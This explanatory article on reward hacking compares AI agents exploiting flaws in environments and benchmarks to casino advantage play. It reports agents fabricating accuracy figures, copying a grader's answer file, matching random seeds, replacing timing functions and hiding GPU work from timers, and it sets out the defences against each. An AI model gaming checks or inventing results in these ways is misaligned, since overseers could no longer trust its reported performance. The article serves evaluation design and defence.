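# How Agents Exploit Hidden Regularities in Training and Test Environments, and What Casino Practice Can Teach

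## What counts as an exploitable regularity?

An exploitable regularity is structure in a game, test or training program that a player can use to win more, but that the designer treated as noise or as out of reach. A well-documented human case comes from *Press Your Luck*, an American game show that first aired on CBS in September 1983. Contestants pressed a button to stop a light that jumped around a board of eighteen squares. Most squares held cash or prizes, but some held a "Whammy", which wiped out the contestant's winnings. Viewers and contestants thought the light moved at random. On 19 May 1984, Michael Larson, an ice cream truck driver from Ohio, repeatedly stopped the light on safe squares and finished with $110,237, almost all of it cash.

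The light followed five fixed patterns, though some retellings say six. According to Nedeff, a researcher for the National Archives of Game Show History, a truly random board would have cost too much, so the show's creator, Bill Carruthers, asked CBS for a computer that could alternate among twelve patterns. The network paid for five. Nedeff says Carruthers warned at the time that a contestant would end up memorising the board, and someone else in the room answered that the show would be lucky to have viewers that devoted.

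Larson recorded the show daily and, after a few months of replaying the tapes, had learned the board's patterns. He aimed for two squares that never held a Whammy and, in the second round, always came with an extra spin, so he could keep his turn going. He survived more than forty spins. If one spin in six hits a Whammy, a contestant who stops the light blindly will survive forty spins about once in 1,500 attempts. CBS executives and lawyers found no rule he had broken, and the network paid him. It then added 20 patterns to the board.

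### Agents, rewards and seeds

Computer programs that learn by trial and error find the same sort of flaws. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent is the program that acts. Its environment is the setting where it acts and receives a score, such as a video game, a simulated room or a folder of broken code with tests to pass. The score is a number called the reward, and whatever assigns it is the grader. A grader can be a test suite, an answer checker, a timer or a second model; a language model used this way is called an LLM judge. The agent picks each action by a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. During training, the policy acts many times and is adjusted to make behaviour that earned reward more likely.

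The designer's purpose affects this loop only through the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of a household robot whose designer wants everything back where it belongs but whose reward measures visible clutter. The robot could score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

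Many environments also need randomness, for dice, shuffled cards or a maze that changes. Computers usually supply it with a pseudo-random number generator (PRNG), a deterministic program whose output looks random. A toy version might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, and it gives the same sequence every time it starts from 7. The starting value, called the seed, determines every number that follows. The same is true of real generators, though they run far longer before they repeat and pass statistical tests that this one would fail.

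In these terms, the *Press Your Luck* board was a generator with five possible seeds. Casino regulators worry about seeding in slot machines too. *Casino Math* (Hannum and Cabot, 2005) lists random seeding among the main tests of a machine's fairness. Each machine must start from a different or random number when someone switches it on or resets it.

### One bet at roulette

Casinos live on a small average advantage buried under a lot of noise. Hannum and Cabot work through a $5 bet on red at a double-zero roulette wheel, which has 38 pockets, 18 of them red. The casino wins $5 with probability 20/38 and loses $5 with probability 18/38. Its average gain per bet is therefore

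$5 × 20/38 − $5 × 18/38 = $0.263,

or 5.26% of the stake. That percentage is the house edge, the share of each bet that a casino expects to keep in the long run.

Each bet wins or loses the player five dollars, and the 26-cent loss is an average. Variance measures how widely the results spread around that average. It is the average squared distance from the mean, here 24.93, and its square root, the standard deviation, is $4.99, about nineteen times the edge. The casino's expected profit grows in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 bets the casino expects to be $26 ahead, with a standard deviation of $50. After 10,000 it expects to be $2,632 ahead, with a standard deviation of $499. Hannum and Cabot put the chance that the player is ahead at 31.4% after 10 bets, 26.5% after 100, 4.5% after 1,000 and about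 one in 15 million after 10,000.

Hold is the share of money that a game keeps, in theory or as measured, but casinos use two denominators to calculate it. For a slot machine, hold is a share of the money wagered. At a table nobody records every bet, so the casino divides its winnings by the "drop", roughly the money that players exchanged for chips. Players bet the same chips repeatedly, which pushes table hold well above the house edge. The Center for Gaming Research's *Nevada Table Games* (2026) gives an average monthly hold for roulette of 18.84% between January 2004 and February 2026. Similarly, a player who changes $100 into chips and makes 72 bets of $5 on red wagers $360 and loses $18.95 on average, about 19% of the drop. Even for all the state's casinos combined, monthly hold ranged from 9.17% to 25.70%, so one month of low hold is weak evidence that somebody has found a flaw.

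### Observing, inferring and tampering

People use "reward hacking", like "beating the system", for acts that have little in common beyond a high score. Sometimes an agent only uses visible structure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress around it. Without altering the game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

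An agent can also infer hidden state from what it can see. Larson observed that two squares were safe, and he inferred from the light's movement which pattern was running and where it would go next. A blackjack card counter similarly uses the cards already dealt to infer what remains, and bets more when the remaining cards favour the player. Hannum and Cabot put a skilled counter's typical edge at 0.5% to 1.5%.

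Tampering means changing the environment or the grader. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a set of tasks for language-model agents that can run code and edit files, Thaman (2026) classifies acts such as editing a verifier or rewriting a scoring script as tampering. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) divide tampering into two kinds. An agent might change the reward function, which is the rule that turns events into a score, or it might corrupt the information that goes into that rule.

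Real episodes can be hard to classify. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to prepare data, train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by RL, read the script for checking submissions, inferred that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with plausible invented figures. It didn't change the checker or the data, but it did fabricate its results, which card counters don't do. Thaman puts the run in a separate category, for agents that skip required steps.

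*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) instead sorts exploits by whether they act on surface features of an answer, on the evaluator, or on the environment. That scheme groups rewriting a test with finding a camera angle that fools the grader, though only the first is tampering in the sense used here. The type of act probably matters more to a designer, because each type needs a different repair. A designer would fix the boat's exploit by changing the score, exploits of inferred state by improving concealment or randomness, and tampering by locking files. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, likewise warns against combining distinct mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking.

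### Advantage play and cheating

Casinos draw a similar line between advantage play and cheating. Advantage play usually means gaining an edge over a casino by lawfully using a game's own features, without tampering. Cheating is a crime, which the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Crimes and Liabilities Concerning Gaming* defines as altering "the elements of chance, method of selection or criteria" that determine a game's result or its payments. This definition is close to that of tampering above.

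The same chapter also forbids several acts that don't alter the game. Players may not bet using knowledge of an outcome that is "not available to all players". They may not claim winnings, with intent to defraud, on a bet they never made, which is perhaps the closest match to the agent with the empty file. They also may not use a device to track cards, project the outcome or analyse probabilities. Counting cards with a hidden computer is therefore a felony in Nevada, although it is lawful to count them in one's head.

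That last rule fits AI awkwardly, because an RL agent is more or less a device for working out which actions lead to high reward. Casinos don't allow such devices inside, but the designer of a training environment puts one there on purpose and has it score as highly as it can.

Hannum and Cabot use "advantage play" more broadly, for any method that overcomes the house edge, and the methods they describe range gradually from ordinary skill to interference with the game. Card counters use information that blackjack players are expected to use under the rules. Shuffle trackers follow groups of cards through the dealer's shuffle, using information that anyone at the table can see but that the rules weren't written to cover. Some players exploit the casino's mistakes. One noticed on an opening night that the payouts of the $1 and $100 slot machines had been swapped, and collected $27,000 in cash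 and free benefits. Others glimpse the dealer's face-down card, which gives a player who uses it perfectly an advantage of about 10%. At the far end of the range, players try to control how the dice land. Courts have disagreed about where in this range crime begins.

AI researchers face the same borderline cases with less law to guide them. One of Thaman's tasks asked for certain entries from a large log file, which would take about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's model o3 listed the contents of its folder, found a file of precomputed answers that belonged to the grader, and copied them out in two steps. The task description neither mentioned the file nor prohibited its use. A gambler would compare this to a dealer leaving a card exposed. Thaman counts it as an exploit, and when he removed access to the file, the same agent did the task honestly. But his automatic rules needed checking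 in such borderline cases. Of 50 flagged runs that he audited by hand, three were false alarms, and in all three the agent had looked at the list of files without using what it found.

The models' own explanations don't settle whether a shortcut counts as an exploit. In 72% of the exploit episodes, the model wrote out a rationale, and Thaman concludes that models often treat the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. In the run with the invented accuracy figures, the model mentioned "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

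Whether an exploit counts as a violation depends largely on the rules the agent is given. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five different prompts to describe the same exploits to coding agents. One asks the agent to hack whenever it can, to help test the environment. Another tells it that its only goal is to pass the grading script. A third is neutral, a fourth calls the hacks undesirable, and a fifth adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them. The same code would obey one of these prompts and violate another. An agent whose designer has written no rule beyond the score is closer to Larson's position. In Nedeff's account, the producer Robert Noah said that "nowhere in the rules did it say that you couldn't pay attention".

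### Random to a person, random to a program

Whether something counts as random depends partly on who is looking and how often. Five patterns seemed random to a viewer who saw each show once at broadcast speed, but not to a man who had a video recorder and a few months to study the recordings.

Hannum found something similar in casino shuffles. Two professional dealers shuffled six-deck packs thirty times, following six procedures modelled on those of Las Vegas casinos, and he recorded where each card ended up. All six procedures failed most tests for mathematical randomness, although the packs would have looked well mixed to players. For two of the procedures, the pattern was obvious from a plot of each card's position before and after the shuffle.

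A program that can replay its environment millions of times can go much further, partly because it can detect tiny edges. Suppose a flaw gives the player a 1% advantage on an even-money bet. The standard deviation of each bet is about the size of the stake, so the expected total gain reaches twice its standard deviation only after about 40,000 bets. That takes about 667 hours at a table with 60 spins an hour, but 40 seconds in a simulator running a thousand spins a second. After a million spins, an edge of 0.2% is just as clear. Repetition helps only if there is a flaw to find. On an unbiased wheel, a million spins would show only that a bet on red loses 5.26% on average.

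Exact replay is a separate advantage that a gambler almost never gets. An environment that restarts from the same seed produces the same events in the same order, as Atari games did in much early RL research. A generator can pass every statistical test for randomness and still allow replay, because the tests check for patterns within one long run, not whether a restart will repeat that run.

Dharna and colleagues recount an interview in which David Silver, one of the researchers behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, explains that RL arrives at new ideas by making small discoveries and stacking them "millions of times over". Silver was talking about good moves, but the process works equally well for exploiting a flaw. The policy doesn't need to contain a description of the pattern or notice it in the human sense. If pressing a button at a particular moment earns a reward every time, training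 makes that press more likely.

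## How do agents exploit randomness that is not random?

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, show how an agent can exploit exact replay. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains that programmers commonly generated chance events with a linear feedback shift register, a simple PRNG that shifts a row of bits by one place at each step and computes the new bit from some of the old ones. The hardware had no outside source of randomness, such as a clock, so programmers had to write the seed into the cartridge, and every play of a game began from the same number.

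To get variety, the programmers drew a number from the generator on every frame, even during the title screen. People start playing at different times, and at 60 frames a second, a half-second delay advances the generator by 30 steps. Other games took their randomness from the player's actions. Either way, the unpredictability came from the human player, so a program that presses the same buttons on the same frames removes it. In *Adventure*, where a bat steals and hides items at random, such a program loses the same item at the same moment in every game.

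*Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same weakness outside Atari, in a Game Boy game whose random number generator also depends on the player's input. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games quickly, already exploit this, and a trained agent could in principle learn a series of button presses that catches a strong Pokémon on the first try.

Hausknecht and Stone measured how much of an agent's score can come from replay. They compared two agents evolved by repeatedly varying neural networks and keeping those that scored well. The first, "memorizing-NEAT", evolved on fully deterministic games. The second, "randomized-NEAT", evolved on the same games with a random action on about one frame in 200. The memorising agent scored higher on the original games, which had no added randomness.

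They then ran both agents on 61 games under three kinds of added randomness, looking for one that would ruin the memorising agent and leave the noise-trained agent alone:

- **Random starts.** The game began with between 0 and 499 idle actions. This changed the memorising agent's score in every game except *Pitfall*, where it scored zero anyway, but it also badly hurt the noise-trained agent.
- **Random actions.** Now and then a random action took the place of the agent's choice. A rate of one frame in 200 was enough to derail the memorising agent, though researchers at the time often used one in 20.
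- **Repeated actions.** Now and then the agent's last action ran for an extra frame. This hurt the memorising agent just as much as random actions did and had very little effect on the noise-trained one.

Hausknecht and Stone preferred repeated actions. Their evidence is fairly thin, because they evaluated each game once per setting and used two agents from the same family, but later results with quite different agents also favored repeated actions.

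### The Brute

In that later work, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues studied the standard software for connecting agents to Atari games. To show what the software's exact replay allows, they tested the Brute, an algorithm that does nothing except replay.

The Brute stores a tree of every sequence of actions it has tried, along with the screens and points that followed. It plays the best sequence found so far, occasionally inserting a random action to look for one that scores higher. In a deterministic game, trying a sequence once is enough to learn exactly how many points it earns. The Brute doesn't have to learn what an enemy looks like, because it identifies its position only by the full history of the current game.

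Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two agents that learn to respond to the screen. DQN (Deep Q-Network) uses a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Sarsa makes the same kind of estimate from visual features that researchers designed by hand. After 50 million frames of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on *Asterix*, against 4,173 for Sarsa and 3,501 for DQN. On *Space Invaders*, it scored about twice as much as either.

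The Brute lost the other three games. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it averaged 1.1 points while the others averaged 32. A point comes only after a complete crossing, so the reason is probably that random changes to a sequence seldom earn anything the Brute could build on. It also can't reuse what worked in one crossing for the next, since each moment has its own place in the tree. Still, in an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

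### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a repair called sticky actions, which is close to the repeated actions that Hausknecht and Stone had favoured. On each frame:

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The environment draws a random number. With probability 0.75 it carries out the agent's choice. With probability 0.25 it ignores the choice and repeats whatever action it carried out on the previous frame.
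3. The agent sees the result and chooses again. It may stick with its choice or change it.

An agent that keeps asking for a new action waits exactly *k* frames with probability 0.75 × 0.25^*k*. The wait averages a third of a frame, which hardly matters to a player who watches the screen. A recorded sequence, however, stays intact only if every change of action takes effect at once, because after a single delay the remaining actions no longer match the state of the game. The chance of avoiding any delay is 0.75^20, or about one in 315, with 20 changes and about one in three trillion with 100.

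The average scores with and without sticky actions were as follows.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Sarsa | Sarsa, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
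| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score on *Asterix* and 90% on *Space Invaders*. The repair also somewhat hurt agents that did not exploit the flaw. Sarsa lost nearly a fifth of its score on the same two games, but DQN's results barely changed outside *Asterix*.

Random starts are a simpler fix, but an agent that trains with 500 possible starts can store a separate sequence for each. Random starts did disrupt the memorising agent in Hausknecht and Stone's test, but that agent had evolved with a single starting point and met the others only during testing. Machado and colleagues point out that the game stays deterministic once it starts, so methods like the Brute still perform well. The Pokémon paper suggests random button presses after each reset, which has the same limitation.

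Random delays can do more harm than sticky actions. In *Q\*bert*, the character hops around a pyramid and dies if it jumps off the edge. If a delay keeps the old action running for a set time, the agent may see that it is about to jump off the edge but be unable to stop. With sticky actions, it can choose not to move, and that choice will probably take effect before the next hop.

### A program that beat a random player every time

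In 1999 Darse Billings organised a programming contest for rock-paper-scissors, also called RoShamBo. Against an opponent who throws at random, every strategy wins a third of the rounds on average, loses a third and draws a third. Billings included an opponent meant to play this way, called Random (Optimal), but it got its throws from an ordinary pseudorandom number generator. In his posts on the *RoShamBo Programming Competition* (Billings, 1999), he announced that Tim Dierks's program Nostradamus had scored 100% against it by reverse-engineering the generator.

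Billings had just told entrants that trying to crack the generator was "not in the spirit of the competition", along with manipulating the tournament program and fiddling with other players' data. He ruled out all three, although in the terms used earlier Nostradamus inferred hidden state and the other two acts are tampering. He kept Nostradamus out of the official event, but congratulated Dierks and named him the winner of an unofficial "supermodified" class. He also said he might replace the generator.

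Truly unpredictable numbers would have kept Billings from reproducing the tournament's results, so he required entrants who brought their own generators to use a fixed seed. Designers of AI environments also want reproducible results, because it is hard to fix a bug or check a result without running the same episode twice. Sticky actions are a compromise that lets researchers who control the seed reproduce their results, while the agent can't predict when its previous action will be repeated.

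Dierks understood that Nostradamus's opponent was a program and set out to reconstruct the opponent's generator. The exploit was complete before the first throw, and reward played no part in finding it. The Brute, by contrast, finds its exploit by scoring points, and each extra action that happens to work leaves it slightly better off. Trial and error would have much more trouble finding Dierks's exploit, because a half-correct reconstruction of a generator usually predicts no better than a guess and so still wins only a third of the rounds. An RL agent that can only choose throws would therefore get little guidance towards the answer. A language-model agent that can read documentation and write code is in a position more like Dierks's.

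### Memorising the training seeds

Using ten or a hundred seeds instead of one makes memorising them harder, but if the set is fixed and the agent encounters it often enough, its score can still reflect memorisation of those particular seeds.

*EdgeBench* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents work on long tasks with repeated feedback from an automated judge. During its development, one task asked for a controller for a simulated two-legged walker, and the judge at first tested every submission on the same episode, generated from a fixed random seed. In the difficult "Hardcore" version of the task, one run scored 301.5 on the judge's seed but averaged about 12 over 100 episodes that it ran locally. Another run searched for the settings of a small hand-written controller directly against the judge's formula. The designers responded by scoring such tasks over several hidden seeds.

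An agent can fit a seed in this way without storing a sequence of actions, simply by picking the best of many attempts. Suppose an agent submits 400 controllers that are all equally good, and that luck on the judge's episode moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 50 points. If the luck is roughly bell-shaped and independent, the best of the 400 will score about 150 points above the average, though it is no better than the rest. Averaging each score over 100 seeds cuts the standard deviation to 5 points and the false gain to about 15. Hiding the seeds also stops the agent from replaying them on its own, and limiting the number of submissions gives it fewer chances at a lucky score. *EdgeBench* adopted submission limits as well.

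### Regularities that survive a new seed

Fresh seeds help only if the correct answer depends on them. KernelBench, a benchmark for AI-written GPU code, had tasks whose correct answers hardly depended on the seed. A model has to write a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor, and the grader compares the kernel's output on random inputs with a reference program's output.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, re-examined the benchmark and removed 43 tasks with its quality filters. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's account of its own repairs, lists the criteria. They included output whose variance barely changed between random seeds, outputs so small that they fell within the noise, and calculations that reduce to a constant.

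The lab's example of a constant is the mean of a softmax. Softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into *n* positive shares that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel could return 1/*n* without reading its input and be correct on every seed. In another task, a softmax came after a step that averaged everything into one number, so the output was always 1.

The lab patched most of the flawed tasks and replaced a task only when no patch would work. It moved the averaging steps, restored missing layers, and removed multiplications that had shrunk outputs to nearly zero. It kept some of the unusual operations that METR had flagged, because real programs use them. It also added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions, since a kernel can pass on ordinary bell-curve inputs and fail on extreme ones. Varying the inputs wouldn't have fixed the softmax task, because its answer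 is the same for every input.

A task generator can also leak the answer through a detail that the designer regards as arbitrary. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents must identify which variables in a dataset cause which others. The generator always listed causes before their effects. A program raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 by considering only earlier variables as possible causes, without working out the direction of cause from the data. New seeds would produce new datasets with causes still listed before effects, so the order of the variables needs to be shuffled too.

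### Can a neural network learn to predict a generator?

Replay requires no understanding of the generator. Prediction is harder because the network has to continue a sequence it has never seen. Several research groups have tested whether transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn to do this.

The simplest target is a linear congruential generator, the family to which the toy generator described earlier belongs. All of them multiply, add and keep a remainder, and the number they divide by, 16 in the toy, is the modulus. The toy's full cycle, starting from 7, is

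7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, and then 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4.

Odd and even numbers alternate. The remainders after dividing by 4 run 3, 2, 1, 0 and then repeat. Each number in the second half differs by 8 from the one eight places earlier, so anyone who spots the pattern can work out the second half from the first.

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that a transformer learns a similar method. They trained networks on many sequences, then tested them on sequences with different multipliers and added constants. A small network they examined copied the low binary digits from the number 2, 4, 8 or more places back, using the largest power of two available, because those digits repeat at that distance. It used other earlier numbers to work out the higher digits. Its accuracy jumped each time the length of the sequence passed a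 power of two.

This worked for moduli up to 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) when training and testing used the same modulus, and up to 2^16 (65,536) when the test modulus was new to the network. With a fixed modulus, the length of sequence the network needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus.

Programmers can make prediction harder by scrambling each number before releasing it. Permuted congruential generators do this, and one of them is the default in NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on small versions, with moduli up to 2^22. The number of outputs a network needed to see to pass 90% accuracy was about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22. For moduli of 2^20 and above, training from scratch failed within the allotted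 budget, so they had to use data or a trained network from a smaller modulus.

NumPy's default generator has a modulus of 2^128. If the same rule held for a modulus that large, which nobody has tested, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs. Tao and Barkeshli cite a conventional mathematical attack from 2020 that recovers the state of the full-size generator from 64 outputs, although it can take 20,000 hours of processor time. That attack also requires knowing the multiplier and the modulus, whereas the transformers had to discover the generator's rule from examples. Tao and Barkeshli leave to future work the cryptographically secure generators that programmers use when an adversary may try to predict the output.

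Results on the Mersenne Twister, the generator in Python's standard random module, are less impressive. In *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, Li and Zeng (2025) trained a transformer on the generator's outputs, cut down to 8, 12 or 16 bits, and reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training data. This shows that a transformer can reproduce a stream it was trained on, which is easier than predicting a new one. From separate prediction tests, they conclude only that transformers have potential as a tool for checking a generator's security.

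After 624 outputs from the Mersenne Twister, a pseudo-random number generator, the rest can be predicted with known algebra. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) reviews an earlier neural network built to make the same predictions. The network's weights depended on just three earlier values, the ones in the generator's formula. It had learned the same algebra and was no faster than using that algebra directly.

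These experiments probably overstate what an agent would learn in ordinary training. The researchers fed their networks long runs of raw output, up to about five billion numbers, and corrected every prediction. An agent in a game sees only the events that the numbers cause, and gets a reward that may have little to do with them. The experiments probably also understate what a capable agent could do, because an agent that can write code could run a published attack instead of learning the pattern in its own network.

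### Have language-model agents done this unaided?

Researchers have documented that an agent can find the seed of an environment's random number generator by trying candidates. Predicting the generator from the numbers it has produced is more complicated, and the research literature up to December 2026 appears to contain no case of a language-model agent doing so without prompting. Companies' safety reports or the press may record one.

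Boulet, Hinaut and Moulin-Frier (2025), in *Software Engineering Agents for Embodied Controller Generation*, asked a coding agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write controllers for Minigrid, a set of small grid-world puzzles. In the harder version, a controller sees only the part of the map in front of it. One of the agent's controllers made copies of the environment, trying up to 200 seeds, until the opening view in a copy matched the real one. It could then read the whole map from the copy, plan a route, and advance the copy in step with the real game.

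Nobody had asked the agent to do this. It didn't need to know how the generator worked, because it could run the same one. Boulet and colleagues noticed such shortcuts particularly on difficult tasks where the agent had found no legitimate solution.

Shao and colleagues describe a larger search, in an adversarial probe they built to test their auditing method. The task was to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The agent's program tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round's data to within a trillionth, and then picked the best option in every round. The program opened no private file, so a reviewer would have had to compare its code with the task's generator to see the problem. In 139 ordinary runs on a version of the same benchmark, the audit found no misleading scores.

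Both searches depended on a short list of possible seeds, so a longer and less guessable seed would have made them harder. At a billion attempts a second, trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10^22 years. A better generator would have made no difference, since the agent was running an exact copy of the generator.

Boulet and colleagues instead told the agent to write only legitimate controllers, and rejected code that used certain unsafe packages. Before that, most successes on the hardest tasks had come from controllers that broke the rules by matching seeds or accessing the running environment directly. The two measures considerably reduced the number of such controllers.

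## How do clocks and timing become exploitable?

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio* (2002) describes an early example of an exploited measurement. The goal was to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. As with the memorising Atari agent, an evolutionary algorithm produced the designs, here by rewiring ten transistors on a real circuit board. The score rewarded a frequency near 25,000 cycles a second. It also rewarded any strong output, even noise, because transistors almost never start oscillating by chance.

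Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well even though an oscilloscope showed that they didn't oscillate stably. They were using the board's metal tracks as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, then amplifying them. The score came from 20 samples over two milliseconds, and the signals stayed steady enough for that long. A longer measurement would probably have revealed the problem, because the circuits' frequency fluctuated rapidly. Some of the working oscillators also depended on the room, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

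### How a speed test works

Many AI agents now earn rewards based on how fast their code runs. The usual task is to write a faster GPU kernel, as in KernelBench. Once the kernel's output matches the reference program's, apart from small rounding differences, the grader runs the kernel many more times, reading the clock before and after, and divides the reference program's time by the kernel's time to get the speedup.

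Careful benchmarks guard against timing noise. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, runs each kernel ten times to warm up the chip, then times 50 runs in each of three trials. It fixes the chip's clock speed and clears the cache before every timed run so that leftover data can't speed up the run.

Even an accurate clock can miss some of a kernel's work, because a GPU can run jobs from several queues, called streams, at once. The main processor adds jobs to a stream without waiting for them to finish. To time a kernel, the grader places a start marker before it in a stream and an end marker after it, and the GPU records when it reaches each one. If the kernel sends jobs to a second stream, the GPU can reach the end marker while those jobs are still running. The grader then waits for all the jobs to finish before it checks the output, so it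 still finds a correct answer. If the reference program and the kernel both take 18 milliseconds, but the kernel spends only one of them in the stream with the markers, the grader will measure an 18-fold speedup.

A kernel can also do its work before or after the timed interval. It may save its answer during the correctness check and return it during the timed runs, or it may return a placeholder and do the calculation only when the grader inspects the result.

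Very short runs are hard to time accurately even when no agent is cheating. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of KernelBench tasks took only microseconds on an NVIDIA H100, so the time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the time it spent working. The lab enlarged the tasks to last between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

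### An 18-fold speedup that was not real

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train a language model to write faster kernels for KernelBench's 250 tasks, with the speedup as the reward. In the initial version, 82 of the 250 programs moved work onto extra streams. The reported 18-fold overall speedup was entirely artificial. After repairs, the average speedup was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold.

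The training method may have helped the exploit spread. Each prompt showed the model two earlier programs with their scores, and the selection favoured high scorers. A program with a hidden stream could therefore earn a large reward and also serve as an example for later attempts.

It isn't clear who first noticed the timing exploit. Li and colleagues say they identified it during their initial training, and that detecting such behaviour often takes careful human inspection. A reader questioned the benchmarking method on the *CUDA-L1* discussion page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and papers. The team replied with a list of changes that included a fix for "the time synchronization issue". Users on GitHub found the placeholder trick. The team now calls the 18-fold speedups "entirely fake" on its project page, DeepReinforce's *CUDA-L1*.

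Li and colleagues also describe precautions against noisy timings. They ran each test on a dedicated GPU, timing the reference and the new kernel in random order for 30 minutes, and used the median of seven group averages as the reward. When a kernel was more than three times as fast as the reference, or more than twice as fast as the previous best, they repeated the test on another GPU and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10%. This removes random errors, but a hidden stream would give much the same false reading on any GPU of that type.

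Instructions in the prompt had not been enough, so the researchers changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish before recording the end time. They also added a second model to inspect any program whose reward jumped sharply, and gave that model the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. They capped each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the average so that one very high score could not dominate training.

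The cap also limits legitimate speedups, some of which are large. One of their kernels, which multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, ran 64 times as fast as the reference because it skipped multiplying by the zeros off the diagonal.

### Types of exploit and countermeasure

Lin and colleagues saw many of the same exploits when they ran their own kernel-writing agents on SOL-ExecBench. They group the exploits into three families: running work where the timer doesn't measure it, storing results for reuse, and altering the environment. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, lists five types that overlap with these. The table combines the two lists.

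| Exploit | Defence in SOL-ExecBench | Defence in CANN Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Run work on another stream or thread | Ban extra streams, count threads, force hidden work to finish | Restrict extra streams |
| Reuse a stored answer | Copy inputs to new memory addresses, check several random inputs | Keep some test cases hidden, run each operator in a fresh process |
| Return a placeholder and calculate later | Accept only ordinary, completed outputs | Same |
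| Replace the timing functions | Check that the functions are unchanged before and after the run | Protect the timing code, reject runs if it is no longer trustworthy |
| Calculate at lower precision | Tighten the error tolerance | Not in its list |
| Call an existing library | Not in its list | Forbid it, and trace the measured work to the submitted kernel |
| Move work to the main processor | Not in its list | Require the kernel to run on the AI chip |

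Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259, used lower precision, which made the kernels faster but solved an easier problem than the one set. Another 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 reused stored answers. Replacing a timing function is tampering in the sense used earlier, and METR has reported that OpenAI's o3 did it in a different test. Hiding work on another stream leaves the timer intact but moves the work where the timer doesn't measure it.

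In one case, a kernel used a feature that records a series of GPU jobs and replays them. The calculation ran during the recording and left a correct answer in memory, but the recording was empty because two software libraries used different streams. The timed replays therefore did nothing. A programmer could make this mistake unintentionally, and an agent that keeps whatever runs fastest would have no reason to correct it.

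The defences have drawbacks. Banning extra streams also bans legitimate uses of them, which Lin and colleagues accept because large kernels for language models usually gain little from using several streams at once. Some submissions contained compiled machine code disguised as text, which Gao and colleagues leave to manual review even though it is hard to read. They publish the principles behind their defences but not the details of what triggers them.

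The hardware's theoretical speed limit can expose a false timing even when the exploit behind it is unknown. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100, which takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds but can happen at the same time, so the minimum is still 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to run faster than that, something is wrong.

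Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both calculate a minimum runtime for each test and investigate any kernel with a shorter measured time. This check misses exploits that keep the measured time above the minimum. A kernel that actually takes ten times the minimum could appear nearly ten times faster without being investigated. The check can also flag legitimate kernels. The minimums in SOL-ExecBench depend on the size of the data but not its values, so a kernel that legitimately skips zeros might beat them.

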